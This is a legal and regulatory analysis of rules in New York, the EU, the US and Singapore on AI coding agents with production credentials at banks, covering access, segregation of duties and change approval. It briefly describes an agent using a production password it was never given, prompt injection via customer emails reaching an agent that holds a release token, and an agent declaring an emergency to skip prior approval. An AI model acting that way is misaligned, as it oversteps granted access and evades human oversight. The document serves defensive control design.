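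DFS has so far dealt with AI by interpreting Part 500. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), DFS declined to add a section on AI when it amended the regulation in 2023, but told firms to account for AI in their risk assessments. Cozen O'Connor's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that a DFS letter of October 16, 2024 added no requirements and described how firms should use the existing ones against AI-related risks. These included risks from attackers and from the firms' own use of AI.

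In October 2025 DFS published a letter on risks from outside suppliers, which matters for any bank that buys AI agents. That December its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, testified to state legislators about AI, but she focused on insurance underwriting and pricing, according to Orrick's *NYDFS’ Asrow testifies on AI use in underwriting and insurance policies* (2025).

DFS came closest to addressing coding agents in two letters it issued on May 21, 2026. One is about AI models that can find and exploit software flaws quickly. The other covers any period of heightened cyber threat, whether caused by AI or something else, such as a geopolitical conflict. Most of the advice concerns defence against attackers. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* notes that it includes reviews of privileged access. The letter on AI models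 also covers the firms' own software. According to a passage Sidley quotes, secure programming may include extra testing and validation, "including human oversight, for AI-generated code prior to deployment in production environments".

That wording leaves a bank considerable freedom. It covers the code but not the credential used to install it, and "human oversight" could mean a person who approves each release or one who only monitors releases and can intervene (a human on the loop). A bank could have a developer read the agent's code and still give the agent the release token.

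The letters are not binding, but DFS has cited earlier ones in its settlements, according to Sidley. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask what testing and human oversight a firm applies to AI-generated code before release, and whether its privileged users have login methods that resist phishing. New York's RAISE Act gives DFS authority over how large AI developers manage risk, so DFS may come to supervise both a bank and the company that supplies its AI model.

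DFS's work on AI agents has concentrated on consumers. In June 2026 Asrow spoke about how existing consumer protections should apply to agents that make purchases and arrange financing, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. Federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of the guidance they issued that year, as Pape (2026) notes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

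DFS followed the speech with a formal request for information in the week of November 30. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used in Financial Services* (2026) reports that DFS is asking about uses and risks, data and training, the actions agents take and the controls on them, and the cybersecurity risks they pose. The request is about agents that deal with consumers, such as those that give financial advice or handle customer service. DFS plans to use the answers in future policy. A bank that wants clearer rules for agents with production credentials could raise the subject in its reply.

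## The European Union's digital resilience rules, article by article

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules on access, segregation of duties and change management. The main law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied to banks, insurers, trading venues and many other financial firms since January 2025. It covers risks from information and communication technology (ICT), the EU's term for computer systems and networks. Most of the detail is in a technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Firms apply the standard in proportion to their size and risk, and some small firms follow a simplified version.

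Neither text mentions AI agents, so whether a rule covers them depends on its wording. Many of the rules refer to accounts, access rights or changes, which covers both agents and people. Some refer to users or staff, so a bank has to ask whether their purpose extends to agents, and a few rules make sense only for people.

### Identity: "natural persons and systems"

Article 20 of the standard, on identity management, is the hardest to apply to AI agents. Its first paragraph requires a firm to uniquely identify and authenticate the "natural persons and systems" that access its information. An agent is almost certainly a system in this sense. *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a guidance paper from Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, classifies AI systems as "network and information systems", which DORA regulates.

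The second paragraph is narrower. It requires a unique identity, with its own user account, for each member of the firm's staff and each employee of an ICT supplier who has access. An agent is neither, so this requirement does not cover it. The paragraph also requires the firm to manage the creation, change, review, deactivation and closure of "all accounts", which includes an agent's account.

The gap matters when a bank runs many agents. The bank must give 20 developers working on its payments software 20 separate identities, but it could register 20 agents doing the same work as one system with one account and argue that it has identified that system uniquely. Its log would then not show which agent changed the code that resends payments.

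The article's purpose favours a separate identity for each agent. Recital 14 (recitals explain a law's aims but impose no duties) allows shared accounts only as an exception, and only if the firm can still establish who is accountable for what happens through them. Letting an agent work through a developer's login is a more serious problem, because the bank has then not identified a system that has access to its information, which arguably breaches the article's first paragraph.

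Article 4 partly fills the gap, because it requires a record of every ICT asset and its owner. BaFin counts an AI model as an ICT asset, so a bank that follows BaFin would record an owner for the model behind each agent. Article 4 does not make that owner responsible for what the agent does.

Article 19 requires staff to know and follow the firm's security policies and to return its equipment when they leave. It does not cover agents. A bank can put its policies in an agent's instructions but cannot discipline the agent for ignoring them.

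### Access rights under Article 21

| Rule | In the payments fix | Does it cover the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need-to-use and least privilege | The release token works only on the payments system | Yes, by its wording |
| No combination of access rights that could get around a control | The agent cannot both edit the code and install any version it likes | Yes, by its wording |
| Few shared accounts, and users identifiable for their actions at all times | The log distinguishes the agent from the developer | By its purpose only |
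| Privileged access as needed or for a single occasion | The token works for one evening | Yes, by its wording |
| Prompt withdrawal when employment ends or the access is no longer necessary | The bank cancels the token after the release | Yes, on the second ground |
| Rights updated at least every six months for critical or important functions, and every year for others | The bank checks the agent's rights to the payments system twice a year | Yes, by its wording |
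| Strong authentication for privileged access | The agent needs more than a stored password | Yes, by its wording |

The rule on combinations of rights is the most useful of these for agents, and section 500.7 of New York's regulation has no equivalent. The rule depends on what an account can do, so a bank cannot satisfy it by listing two names on a form. It is meant to prevent combinations such as the right to edit the payments code and the right to install any package, which together could let an agent bypass the reviewer. A bank whose release system refuses unapproved packages has a good case that it complies.

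The rule on shared accounts is less clear. It requires the bank to be able to identify users "for the actions performed", but the standard does not define "user". If only people are users, a log that names the developer may be enough, although a developer who was away while the agent acted did not perform its actions in any ordinary sense.

The EU standard requires strong authentication methods for privileged access and for critical systems, whether a person or software is logging in. This is simpler than New York's main multi-factor rule, which applies to "any individual".

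### Writing and testing the fix

Under Article 8, a bank must develop and test software in environments separate from production. It must consider accounts and connections as well as data when it separates them. If an agent writes, tests and releases the payments fix under a single account, that account links the two environments the bank is supposed to keep apart. Article 8 applies to the environments, so it covers any person or agent working in them.

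The bank may test in production only if it justifies the test, limits how long it lasts and gets approval from the relevant function. An agent that edited code on the live server to fix a failed installation would be developing in production without approval, even if the edit was correct.

The agent may also need real payment records to reproduce the fault. Article 16 allows test systems to hold production data only in anonymized, pseudonymized or randomized form. The bank can approve an exception for a specific test and a limited period, but it has to report the exception to the staff who manage ICT risk.

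Article 16 also requires source code reviews that include static testing, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. The wording covers code that an agent wrote. It does not specify who must do the review, so a bank could drop the second developer, have the agent check its own work and still comply with this article. Separate tests must show that the system performs as intended, but the agent could write and run those too. The analyst's manual check serves the article's purpose, although the wording does not require it.

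The bank could catch a misreading of the ticket before testing begins. Article 16 emphasizes approval of a system's requirements by the relevant business function and the system's owner. If the agent has to write down how it defines a duplicate before it starts coding, the analyst can correct any mistake in it in a minute.

### Who may approve the change

Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings, so its wording covers the agent's fix. The bank must document the purpose of each change, test the change and prepare a way to reverse it. It must also keep the functions that approve changes independent of the functions that request and implement them.

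The independence rule does not require different parties to write and install a change, so a single agent could write, test and release the payments fix, provided an independent function approved it. The case for keeping a separate release engineer therefore rests mainly on Article 21's rule on combinations of access rights.

The article also refers to functions, not people. If the developer who gave the agent the ticket also approves the result, the bank has plainly broken the rule. The rule is less clear if a second AI agent approves it. The bank could place that agent under a separate release team and argue that the team is an independent function. But if both agents run on the same model, they may well misread "duplicate payment" in the same way. According to Recital 17, the separation exists so that firms evaluate changes objectively, and approval by a near-copy of the agent that made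 the change adds little objectivity. The article's purpose therefore weighs against such an approval, although its wording could allow it.

Changes to the agent itself also fall under Article 17. If the bank replaces the underlying model, it has changed its software and has to test and approve the replacement.

A bank must have procedures with "adequate safeguards" for emergency changes, but it may assess and approve these changes after installation instead of before. The standard does not define an emergency or specify who can declare one. Many banks would treat duplicate payments as an emergency, and an agent allowed to declare one could install its fix at night and leave the approval until morning. The obvious safeguard is to let only a person declare an emergency.

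Banks are under pressure to make changes faster. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reports that Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's (ECB) supervisory arm, told banks that their lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos model did not excuse slow patching. But faster changes also carry risk. BaFin's risk report for 2026 found that ICT incidents often result from changes and updates, according to Mondaq's *BaFin publishes its 2026 Risks in Focus*.

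### BaFin's guidance of December 2025

BaFin's paper applies DORA and the standard to AI systems at each stage, from development to retirement. BaFin says the same rules apply to code whether a person or a machine wrote it. It adds that code from an AI assistant may call other AI functions that the user does not know about, and suggests static analysis to find them. The rules also apply to business departments outside IT, which can now build complex applications with an AI assistant.

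BaFin describes independent review, documented tests and a fallback procedure as typical for any change to an AI system. Depending on the risk, it also suggests keeping a complete record of the system's decisions and model versions. Such a record would go further than Article 12 of the standard, which requires tamper-resistant logs of access and changes but doesn't require logging which model was in use.

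The paper is less helpful on agents. BaFin took its definition of an AI system from the EU's AI Act but explicitly left out the parts on autonomy and adaptiveness. The case study is an assistant that helps employees write texts, emails and presentations. Some of the paper's suggestions would also suit a coding agent, such as isolating the model from connected systems and having a person check security-critical answers. BaFin does not discuss whether a system that acts by itself should hold a release token.

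BaFin also describes the paper as optional help that sets no supervisory expectations and is not a binding interpretation of DORA. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) is firmer, telling clients that firms must fully embed AI systems in their existing ICT governance and testing and will face closer scrutiny. DORA does impose a binding duty to manage ICT risk, but a bank could disregard any particular suggestion in BaFin's paper if it met that duty in another way.

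### The ECB and the European supervisory authorities

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. *AI Principles*, published in the newsletter ecbwatch, notes that Pedro Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, outlined some principles on AI in a speech. Before then, the ECB had issued guidance on machine learning in banks' internal models but no detailed policy on AI more broadly, according to the newsletter.

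Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a statement of the ECB's position, said that more than 85 percent of large banks under European supervision use AI. He listed IT operations, including coding and system maintenance, among the main areas of deployment. This is where an agent is most likely to need production credentials. His main complaint was that supervisors keep finding responsibility split between IT, data science teams, business lines and control functions, without clear accountability. He said that AI does not dilute responsibility and, if anything, "raises the bar."

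Machado mentioned agentic AI only as one reason adoption is accelerating. He promised closer attention to generative AI under the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), but did not discuss what permissions an agent should have.

In the summer of 2026 the authorities concentrated on cyberattacks. On July 7 Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told bank chief executives to submit plans by October 31 for dealing with AI-enabled threats, according to MLex's *Big banks should submit AI cybersecurity action plan by Oct. 31* (2026). The ECB was concerned that new models shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it, as A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* explains.

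The three European supervisory authorities (ESAs), for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, followed on July 31 with a joint statement on the ICT risks of the most capable AI models. ESMA (2026), the securities authority, summarized it as a call for a consistent, risk-based approach across the financial sector. The statement builds on the ECB's letter, a warning about systemic cyber risks and a European Commission plan on cybersecurity and AI, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026). All three are mainly about security threats and contain little about the credentials of a bank's own agents.

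*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that US and European bank regulators were scrutinizing AI agents, cybersecurity safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions.

### When an outside company runs the agent

Many banks will rent a coding agent instead of building one. The supplier may rent the AI model from a second company and run everything in a third company's cloud. DORA leaves the bank fully responsible for meeting its obligations, whatever it buys from suppliers. The standard also requires the bank to agree with the supplier on who handles which security tasks and to keep enough expertise of its own to manage the service.

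The gap in Article 20 is wider when the agent belongs to a supplier. The bank has to give a unique identity to a supplier's engineer who logs in to repair the payments software, but only the general duty to identify systems applies if the supplier's agent does the same work. The bank may not know how many agents are behind one connection.

The wording of DORA's contract rules (Articles 28 to 30) covers an agent run by a supplier, because the rules apply to ICT services of any kind. Before signing, the bank must assess the risks and the supplier's suitability. BaFin advises banks to include later changes to the AI system in this assessment, even if the supplier makes all of them. The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract and where it processes data.

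Stricter terms apply if the service supports a critical or important function, which an agent that releases payments code almost certainly does. The bank and its supervisor then need the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier. BaFin thinks inspection rights should extend to subcontractors so that the bank can see AI logs. Those logs might be the only way to find out why a rented agent issued a particular command.

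BaFin also warns that suppliers sometimes change a model without announcing it. The bank cannot test and approve a change it does not know about, so Article 17 works only if the contract requires the supplier to give notice. Even then, the supplier may switch models faster than the bank can test the new one.

Inspection rights help mostly after something has gone wrong. To stop a faulty release, the bank needs to issue the release token from its own system and route the agent's commands through a server it controls. It can then cut the agent off without calling the supplier.

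### Does the text need to change?

There is a good argument for leaving the rules alone. Most of the articles, as written, cover an agent because they regulate accounts, rights and changes. A rule specific to AI agents might be out of date before it applied, since the technical standard appeared in the EU's Official Journal 18 months after DORA itself. BaFin concluded that DORA's requirements are enough to manage the ICT risks of AI systems. Machado called the ECB's approach "technology-neutral" and said the ECB supervises how banks apply technologies, not the technologies themselves.

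The argument against a neutral text is that each bank must guess what it requires. Suppose one bank gives every agent its own identity and has a person outside the team approve each change. A second bank runs all its agents under one identity and lets another agent approve their work. Both can defend their choice from the text, but the second bank spends less, and the first cannot know whether supervisors will ever require the second to do the same. The text is also not entirely neutral, because its requirement to assign unique identities mentions staff but not machines.

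Machado also gave some support to this side, saying that AI brings "qualitative changes that cannot be addressed simply by expanding the existing frameworks". But he was describing the frameworks banks use to manage AI, after workshops on credit risk and fraud detection, so his remark is weak evidence that the law itself is inadequate.

Guidance could probably settle the question of identity. According to the ESAs' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the three authorities have a mandate to make supervisors' practice more consistent. Within the existing wording of Article 20, they could explain that each agent with its own task and permissions counts as a separate system. Approval is more difficult because nothing in Article 17 requires a human approver. If the EU wants a person to approve every change an agent makes, it would probably have to amend the standard.

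## United States federal supervisors: agents left out, then examined

US federal supervisors have nothing as detailed and binding as the EU's technical standard. Most of their expectations for access, segregation of duties and change management are in guidelines and examination handbooks that predate AI agents. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC revised their guidance on the models banks use but excluded agents. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, including agents, but said the framework set no expectations for banks.

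### The April guidance on model risk

Banks use quantitative models to make decisions such as who gets a loan. They test, approve and monitor those models through model risk management. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on this in 2011, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew an examiners' handbook booklet, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

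The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that failing to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

The guidance's principle of "effective challenge" would have suited AI agents. It means that objective experts criticize a model and can get it changed, which requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to be heard. A bank could use the same test to choose who reviews a coding agent before it gets a release token. But even for the models it covers, the guidance is a weak basis for segregation of duties, because it allows developers to test their own models and treats the rigor of a review as more important than the reviewers' place in the organization.

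In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". A coding agent might have fallen outside the guidance anyway, because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and a coding agent mostly produces code and commands. The footnote probably matters more for a generative system that scores loan applicants.

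The same footnote adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls over any tool the guidance leaves out. Commentators in American Banker disagree about how much this helps. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing expectations still apply and that the footnote "is not a reprieve". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* stresses that bankers have to sort out many concerns about agents on their own.

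Both are right, but about different things. The footnote makes it hard for a bank to claim that the agencies exempted its AI agents from all oversight. But it specifies no controls and only refers the bank to its own practices. If those practices don't mention release tokens, the footnote gives the bank no guidance on who should hold one.

In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" that would cover banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. In June, Senator Mark Warner urged the Treasury secretary to bring industry and others together to clarify how financial firms may use agents. Warner (2026) wrote that the lack of clarity holds back innovation and puts firms and their customers at risk.

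### The older expectations on access and change

The April footnote limits only the model risk guidance. Whether an agent may hold a release token falls under access and change control, and the agencies did not withdraw their documents on those subjects. In June the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) still listed cybersecurity regulations and supervisory guidance as part of its bank oversight.

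The broadest of these documents is the agencies' safety and soundness standards, which call for internal controls suited to a bank's size and the risk of its activities, including clear lines of authority and adequate procedures to safeguard assets. The standards do not mention machine accounts or software releases, so an examiner would have to argue that a bank lacked adequate safeguards if it gave an agent an unrestricted release token. If a bank falls short of the standards, its supervisor can demand a plan to comply and can issue an order if the bank does not carry it out.

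The interagency guidelines on information security are more specific, but parts of them assume human staff. They refer to access to customer information by "authorized individuals", and a sensible reading is that an authorized person must be responsible for what a machine account does. A literal reading would bar every machine account from customer information, including the one that totals card payments overnight, and no bank operates that way. The purpose of segregating duties applies equally to agents, but a bank might argue that the item containing it covers only employees, because the same item includes employee background checks.

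The FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2021) counts service accounts, applications and devices as users, alongside employees and outside suppliers. An agent with its own machine account is therefore a user, which is less certain under the EU's standard. Where a single password is too weak for the risk, the guidance recommends multi-factor authentication or a control of equivalent strength. A short-lived token that works from one server could qualify as an equivalent control.

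The FFIEC examination handbooks give the most guidance on segregation of duties and change management. A developer whose coding agent writes, tests and installs a payments fix does not meet their call for "more than one person", and adding a second agent as reviewer would still leave only one person involved. The handbooks' steps for program changes also apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

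The OCC's (2023) cybersecurity examination procedures refer examiners to three of these booklets for assessing how a bank assigns roles and responsibilities and audits its technology.

### What the OCC calls "super intelligence"

By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites Reuters. Examiners asked about higher-risk uses such as lending and sanctions screening, but the agencies treated this mainly as fact-finding and did not require particular practices. *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, had already interpreted the OCC's May risk report as a sign that guidance was coming. The risk report warned that AI helps criminals commit fraud and attack banks.

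The OCC published its framework on November 4 as a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name comes from a recent executive order. The OCC uses it for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities, rather than for machines that outperform people at everything. The OCC disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

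The framework addresses the generative and agentic AI that the April guidance left out. The OCC notes that its model risk principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is more applicable to those two kinds. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, if an agent's faulty release stops payments, that is an operational risk like any other failed release.

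The document groups sixteen components into six "pillars". The table applies each pillar to the payments fix, with illustrative questions that do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The actions the agent may carry out | Is it supposed to release code, or only to write and test it? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | How many payments could a bad release affect before anyone noticed? |
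| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Does the release system refuse a package that lacks approvals? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Who takes over if the developer responsible for it leaves? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from a failure | Can staff cancel the token and restore the old version the same evening? |
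| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did someone last try to install an unapproved package? |

### Permitted use and the scope of permissions

The first component concerns what an agent is for. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document this before it deploys the agent and again after a material change. The record may cover:

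- what the agent is and is not designed to do
- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it may access
- what actions it could take
- when a person may need to review its work or suspend it

The bank might write that the payments agent may change only the code that resends transfers, that only developers on the payments team may start it, and that it may request a release but not install one. The bank might also require the agent to stop and call a person if an installation fails.

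Banks could easily overlook the item on who or what may start the agent. If a bank connected its ticket system to the agent so that every new ticket started a run, anyone who can file a ticket could give instructions to software that holds a production credential. New York's section 500.7 limits what a privileged account can do but has no rule about who may start an agent that uses one.

An examiner can compare an agent's written purpose with the permissions on its account and show the bank any that go beyond it. Without that record, the bank could later describe the agent's job in whatever way justified its access. A written purpose does not restrain an agent whose token can install any package.

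A bank may also consider permission scope when it classifies an agent's risk. Morrison Foerster lists other factors, including the agent's autonomy, the consequences of its decisions and whether they are reversible. All of these point toward a higher classification once the payments agent gets the release token. This includes reversibility, because a rollback restores the old software but doesn't recover money the bank has already sent twice.

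In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. For coding agents, this suggests that a bank should worry more about a basic agent with a release token than about the most advanced model confined to a test system. A bank can also list an account's permissions much more easily than it can measure a model's capability.

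The comparison is limited because a more capable agent may be able to do more with the same permissions. For example, it might find a production password left in the code repository and use it to finish its task. The bank would have classified the agent by the permissions it intended to grant, but the risk depended on everything the agent could reach. A bank that follows the OCC's principle therefore still has to check for credentials the agent was never meant to have, and check more carefully as models improve.

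The cybersecurity component suggests that banks treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, the set of points an attacker could use to get in or do damage. Security teams traditionally count things like login pages and network connections. An agent's permissions also count because an attacker can use them through prompt injection, without stealing a password.

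The combination of permissions an agent holds matters most. An agent that can read customers' emails but can't change anything is of little use to an attacker. An agent that holds the release token but reads only approved tickets is also fairly hard for an outsider to misuse. But if one agent reads customers' emails and holds the token, anyone who can email the bank may be able to reach its payments software. The bank can prevent this by using two agents, as long as the one that reads the emails cannot freely instruct the one that holds the token.

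### Approval, monitoring and who does the approving

The framework distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves the agent's actions, and a human on the loop, who monitors them. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the person monitoring has the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". A bank may choose between the two roles based on the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, and the reversibility and number of its actions.

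The words about practical ability set a fairly demanding standard for monitoring. If the agent installs its fix on every payments server in ten seconds, an engineer watching a screen cannot stop it, even with the authority to do so. The bank could give the engineer time to intervene by having the release system install the fix on one server and wait half an hour before continuing. The engineer also needs a way to stop the release without the agent's cooperation, such as cancelling its token.

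A high number of actions can be a reason either to monitor an agent or to have a person approve its changes first. If an agent makes hundreds of small changes a day, nobody can read each one properly, which favours monitoring. But the agent can also repeat a mistake hundreds of times before the person monitoring it understands what has happened, which favours approval. A bank might require approval for changes to the code that moves money, and only monitor changes to the wording of an internal web page.

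None of the sixteen components is specifically about segregation of duties. The closest ones cover human approval, governance, and internal audit and independent challenge. The definition of a human in the loop, as the law firm summarizes it, covers when a person approves an action, but not who that person must be. A bank could therefore have a human in the loop without segregation of duties if the developer who directed the agent also approved its release.

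The other components only partly close this gap. Governance may include authority to approve an agent at important stages, such as its first deployment, but that is different from approving each change the agent makes. The OCC adds that more independent validation may be appropriate for higher-consequence uses, and an examiner could ask for that at a large bank's payments system. An examiner who wants a rule that the approver must be someone else would still do better to use the FFIEC handbooks, which the framework is supposed to supplement.

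### No expectations, but probably some compliance

The OCC took care to keep banks from treating the framework as a rule. It does not expect them to use the document to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and the document sets no enforceable standards. The wording is tentative throughout. The OCC writes that a bank's controls "could" become more intensive as the consequences of failure grow, and it calls its considerations and its method for sorting agents into risk tiers "illustrative".

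In *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, Schroeder (2026) reports for Reuters that the framework isn't legally binding but that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. An examiner who has the framework may ask who can start an agent or how staff would suspend it, so a bank that has prepared its answers will have an easier examination. The law firm Morrison Foerster presented the main points to clients as matters to be aware of when they use AI, and described the framework as insight into what examiners may consider.

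The OCC had already made a similar disclaimer in 2023, when it released its cybersecurity work program for examiners. It said that the program created no new expectations and that banks did not have to use it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

Since then, the ways an examiner can respond to a poor answer have changed. A joint rule from the OCC and the FDIC ties formal criticism mainly to material financial harm. It took effect two days before the OCC published the framework. In its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), the Federal Reserve similarly tells its examiners to put material financial risks first and to use nonbinding observations for lesser shortcomings. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* that the OCC is also limiting how many days its examiners spend at banks.

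The framework will therefore probably affect banks' documentation most. Recording an agent's purpose and naming its owner costs little, and a bank can show an examiner the record. Keeping a release engineer on duty every evening costs much more, and a bank that wants to save the money can point out that the OCC never asked for it. The largest banks can't make that argument as easily, because a failure in their payments systems could easily be material.

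### Brokers and the Treasury's voluntary framework

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers under the SEC's oversight, has been more direct about what agents can do wrong. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without a person's approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and that their long chains of steps can make an outcome hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider monitoring which systems an agent can access, deciding where to put a human in the loop, logging the agent's actions and limiting its behaviour.

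These suggestions create no new requirements, but some binding rules do apply to brokers. The Market Access Rule covers orders that an agent sends to an exchange, as it covers orders from any other source. If an agent releases a new version of the order router, as Knight's technician did, more general duties of supervision apply.

In February 2026 the Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that adapts NIST's general one for AI risk to financial firms. It matches 230 control objectives to how far a firm has gone in adopting AI, so a bank that is only trying out a coding agent would start with fewer of them. A bank can use the list to find gaps, and an examiner may recognize its structure but doesn't have to use it.

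### Do the agencies need new rules?

Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. The ABA Banking Journal reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for adaptable guidance because the technology is changing so fast.

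Pape reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes a narrower demand, made in October by the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The senator urged regulators to scrap the recent policies that make it harder to criticize a bank, saying the policies could obstruct the oversight that growing AI risks require. The same month, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

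The substantive case for relying on existing tools is fairly strong for agents with production credentials. An examiner who applies the FFIEC handbooks to the payments fix can already object that the same person directed and approved the change, that the agent's account has more access than it needs, or that there is no rollback plan. A new law would add little to these objections.

The case is weaker on enforcement, because the handbooks matter only if a bank believes that ignoring them has consequences, and the November rule makes consequences less likely. The senator's demand addresses this problem more directly than a new AI statute would, but it would also bring back the criticism of paperwork that the agencies wanted to end. A smaller step would be to amend the information security guidelines so that segregation of duties clearly covers AI agents. Examiners would then not have to argue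 over whether "employees" includes agents, though the higher threshold for formal criticism would remain.

In September, without waiting for Congress, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, although most of the very largest are national banks supervised by the OCC.

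## Singapore: general technology rules, AI guidelines and an industry handbook

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and its only financial supervisor. Three sets of guidance apply to AI agents: MAS's general guidelines on technology risk from 2021, its guidelines on AI risk from October 2026, and a handbook that financial firms wrote with its support. None of them is legally binding, unlike the EU's technical standard. MAS also issues binding notices, including one on cyber hygiene that requires banks to secure their administrative accounts.

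### The technology guidelines of 2021

Under MAS's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021), each firm applies the guidance in proportion to its risk and complexity. When MAS supervises a firm, it considers how well the firm observes "the spirit of the Guidelines". Much of the text refers to staff, but a bank can't rely on that wording to exempt AI agents as safely as it could with a binding rule that a court would read closely.

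The guidelines are stricter than the EU standard on software releases. Article 17 of that standard lets one agent write, test and install a payments fix if an independent function approves it. MAS expects banks to keep the development, testing and release functions separate, including where software automates the work, which plainly covers an agent. A second paragraph is narrower because it refers to people, requiring that "no single individual" should be able to develop code, compile it (turn it into a form that runs) and move it between environments.

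If a bank gave one agent three accounts, one for each function, the permissions would be separate, but the agent could still use all three in turn. The bank would have a better case that it complies if different teams controlled the accounts and no single run of the agent could use more than one.

Change management under the guidelines involves more people than the payments fix in the earlier example did. A change advisory board of business and IT managers approves and prioritises changes. Business and IT management also approve the test plan, and the bank needs signed acceptance of the test results before release. If the plan included two equal invoices from the same supplier, the test would catch an agent that had misunderstood "duplicate payment". The guidelines also call for a backup, a rollback plan, logs of the change, and controls that keep code traceable and intact as it moves between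 environments. The fingerprint check on the finished package is one such control.

For emergencies, MAS expects the bank to identify in advance who may approve a change, so a bank can keep agents off that list.

The rules on accounts are less detailed. The bank should grant privileged access only when someone needs it, and log and review what the account does. Under a short paragraph on machine accounts, the bank should manage them and monitor them for suspicious or unauthorized activity. The paragraph does not call for a named owner or an expiry date. In a separate passage on connections between programs that exchange confidential data, the guidelines recommend that access tokens expire after a reasonable time. A bank could sensibly apply the same practice to a release token.

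The guidelines cover agents from outside suppliers fairly well, because a bank should apply the same monitoring and restrictions to service providers with access to its systems as it does to its own staff. If a supplier's agent repairs the payments software, the bank can't reasonably monitor it less closely than it would one of its own engineers.

### "Never alone" when one party is an agent

MAS names three principles for granting staff access: least privilege, segregation of duties and "never alone". "Never alone" applies to sensitive system functions, such as creating cryptographic keys, generating PINs and using administrative accounts. It requires either that more than one person carry out the function at the same time, or that one person perform it and another check it. A bank should assume the principle also applies to a release token that can install any package on the payments system,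 because such a token is similar enough to an administrative account.

The definition refers only to people, so the result depends on how the bank counts the agent.

| Who installs the fix | Who checks it | People involved | Does it fit the definition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer's agent | The same developer | One | No |
| A developer's agent | A second developer | Two | Yes, if the first developer counts as performing the release |
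| A release engineer | An agent | One | No |
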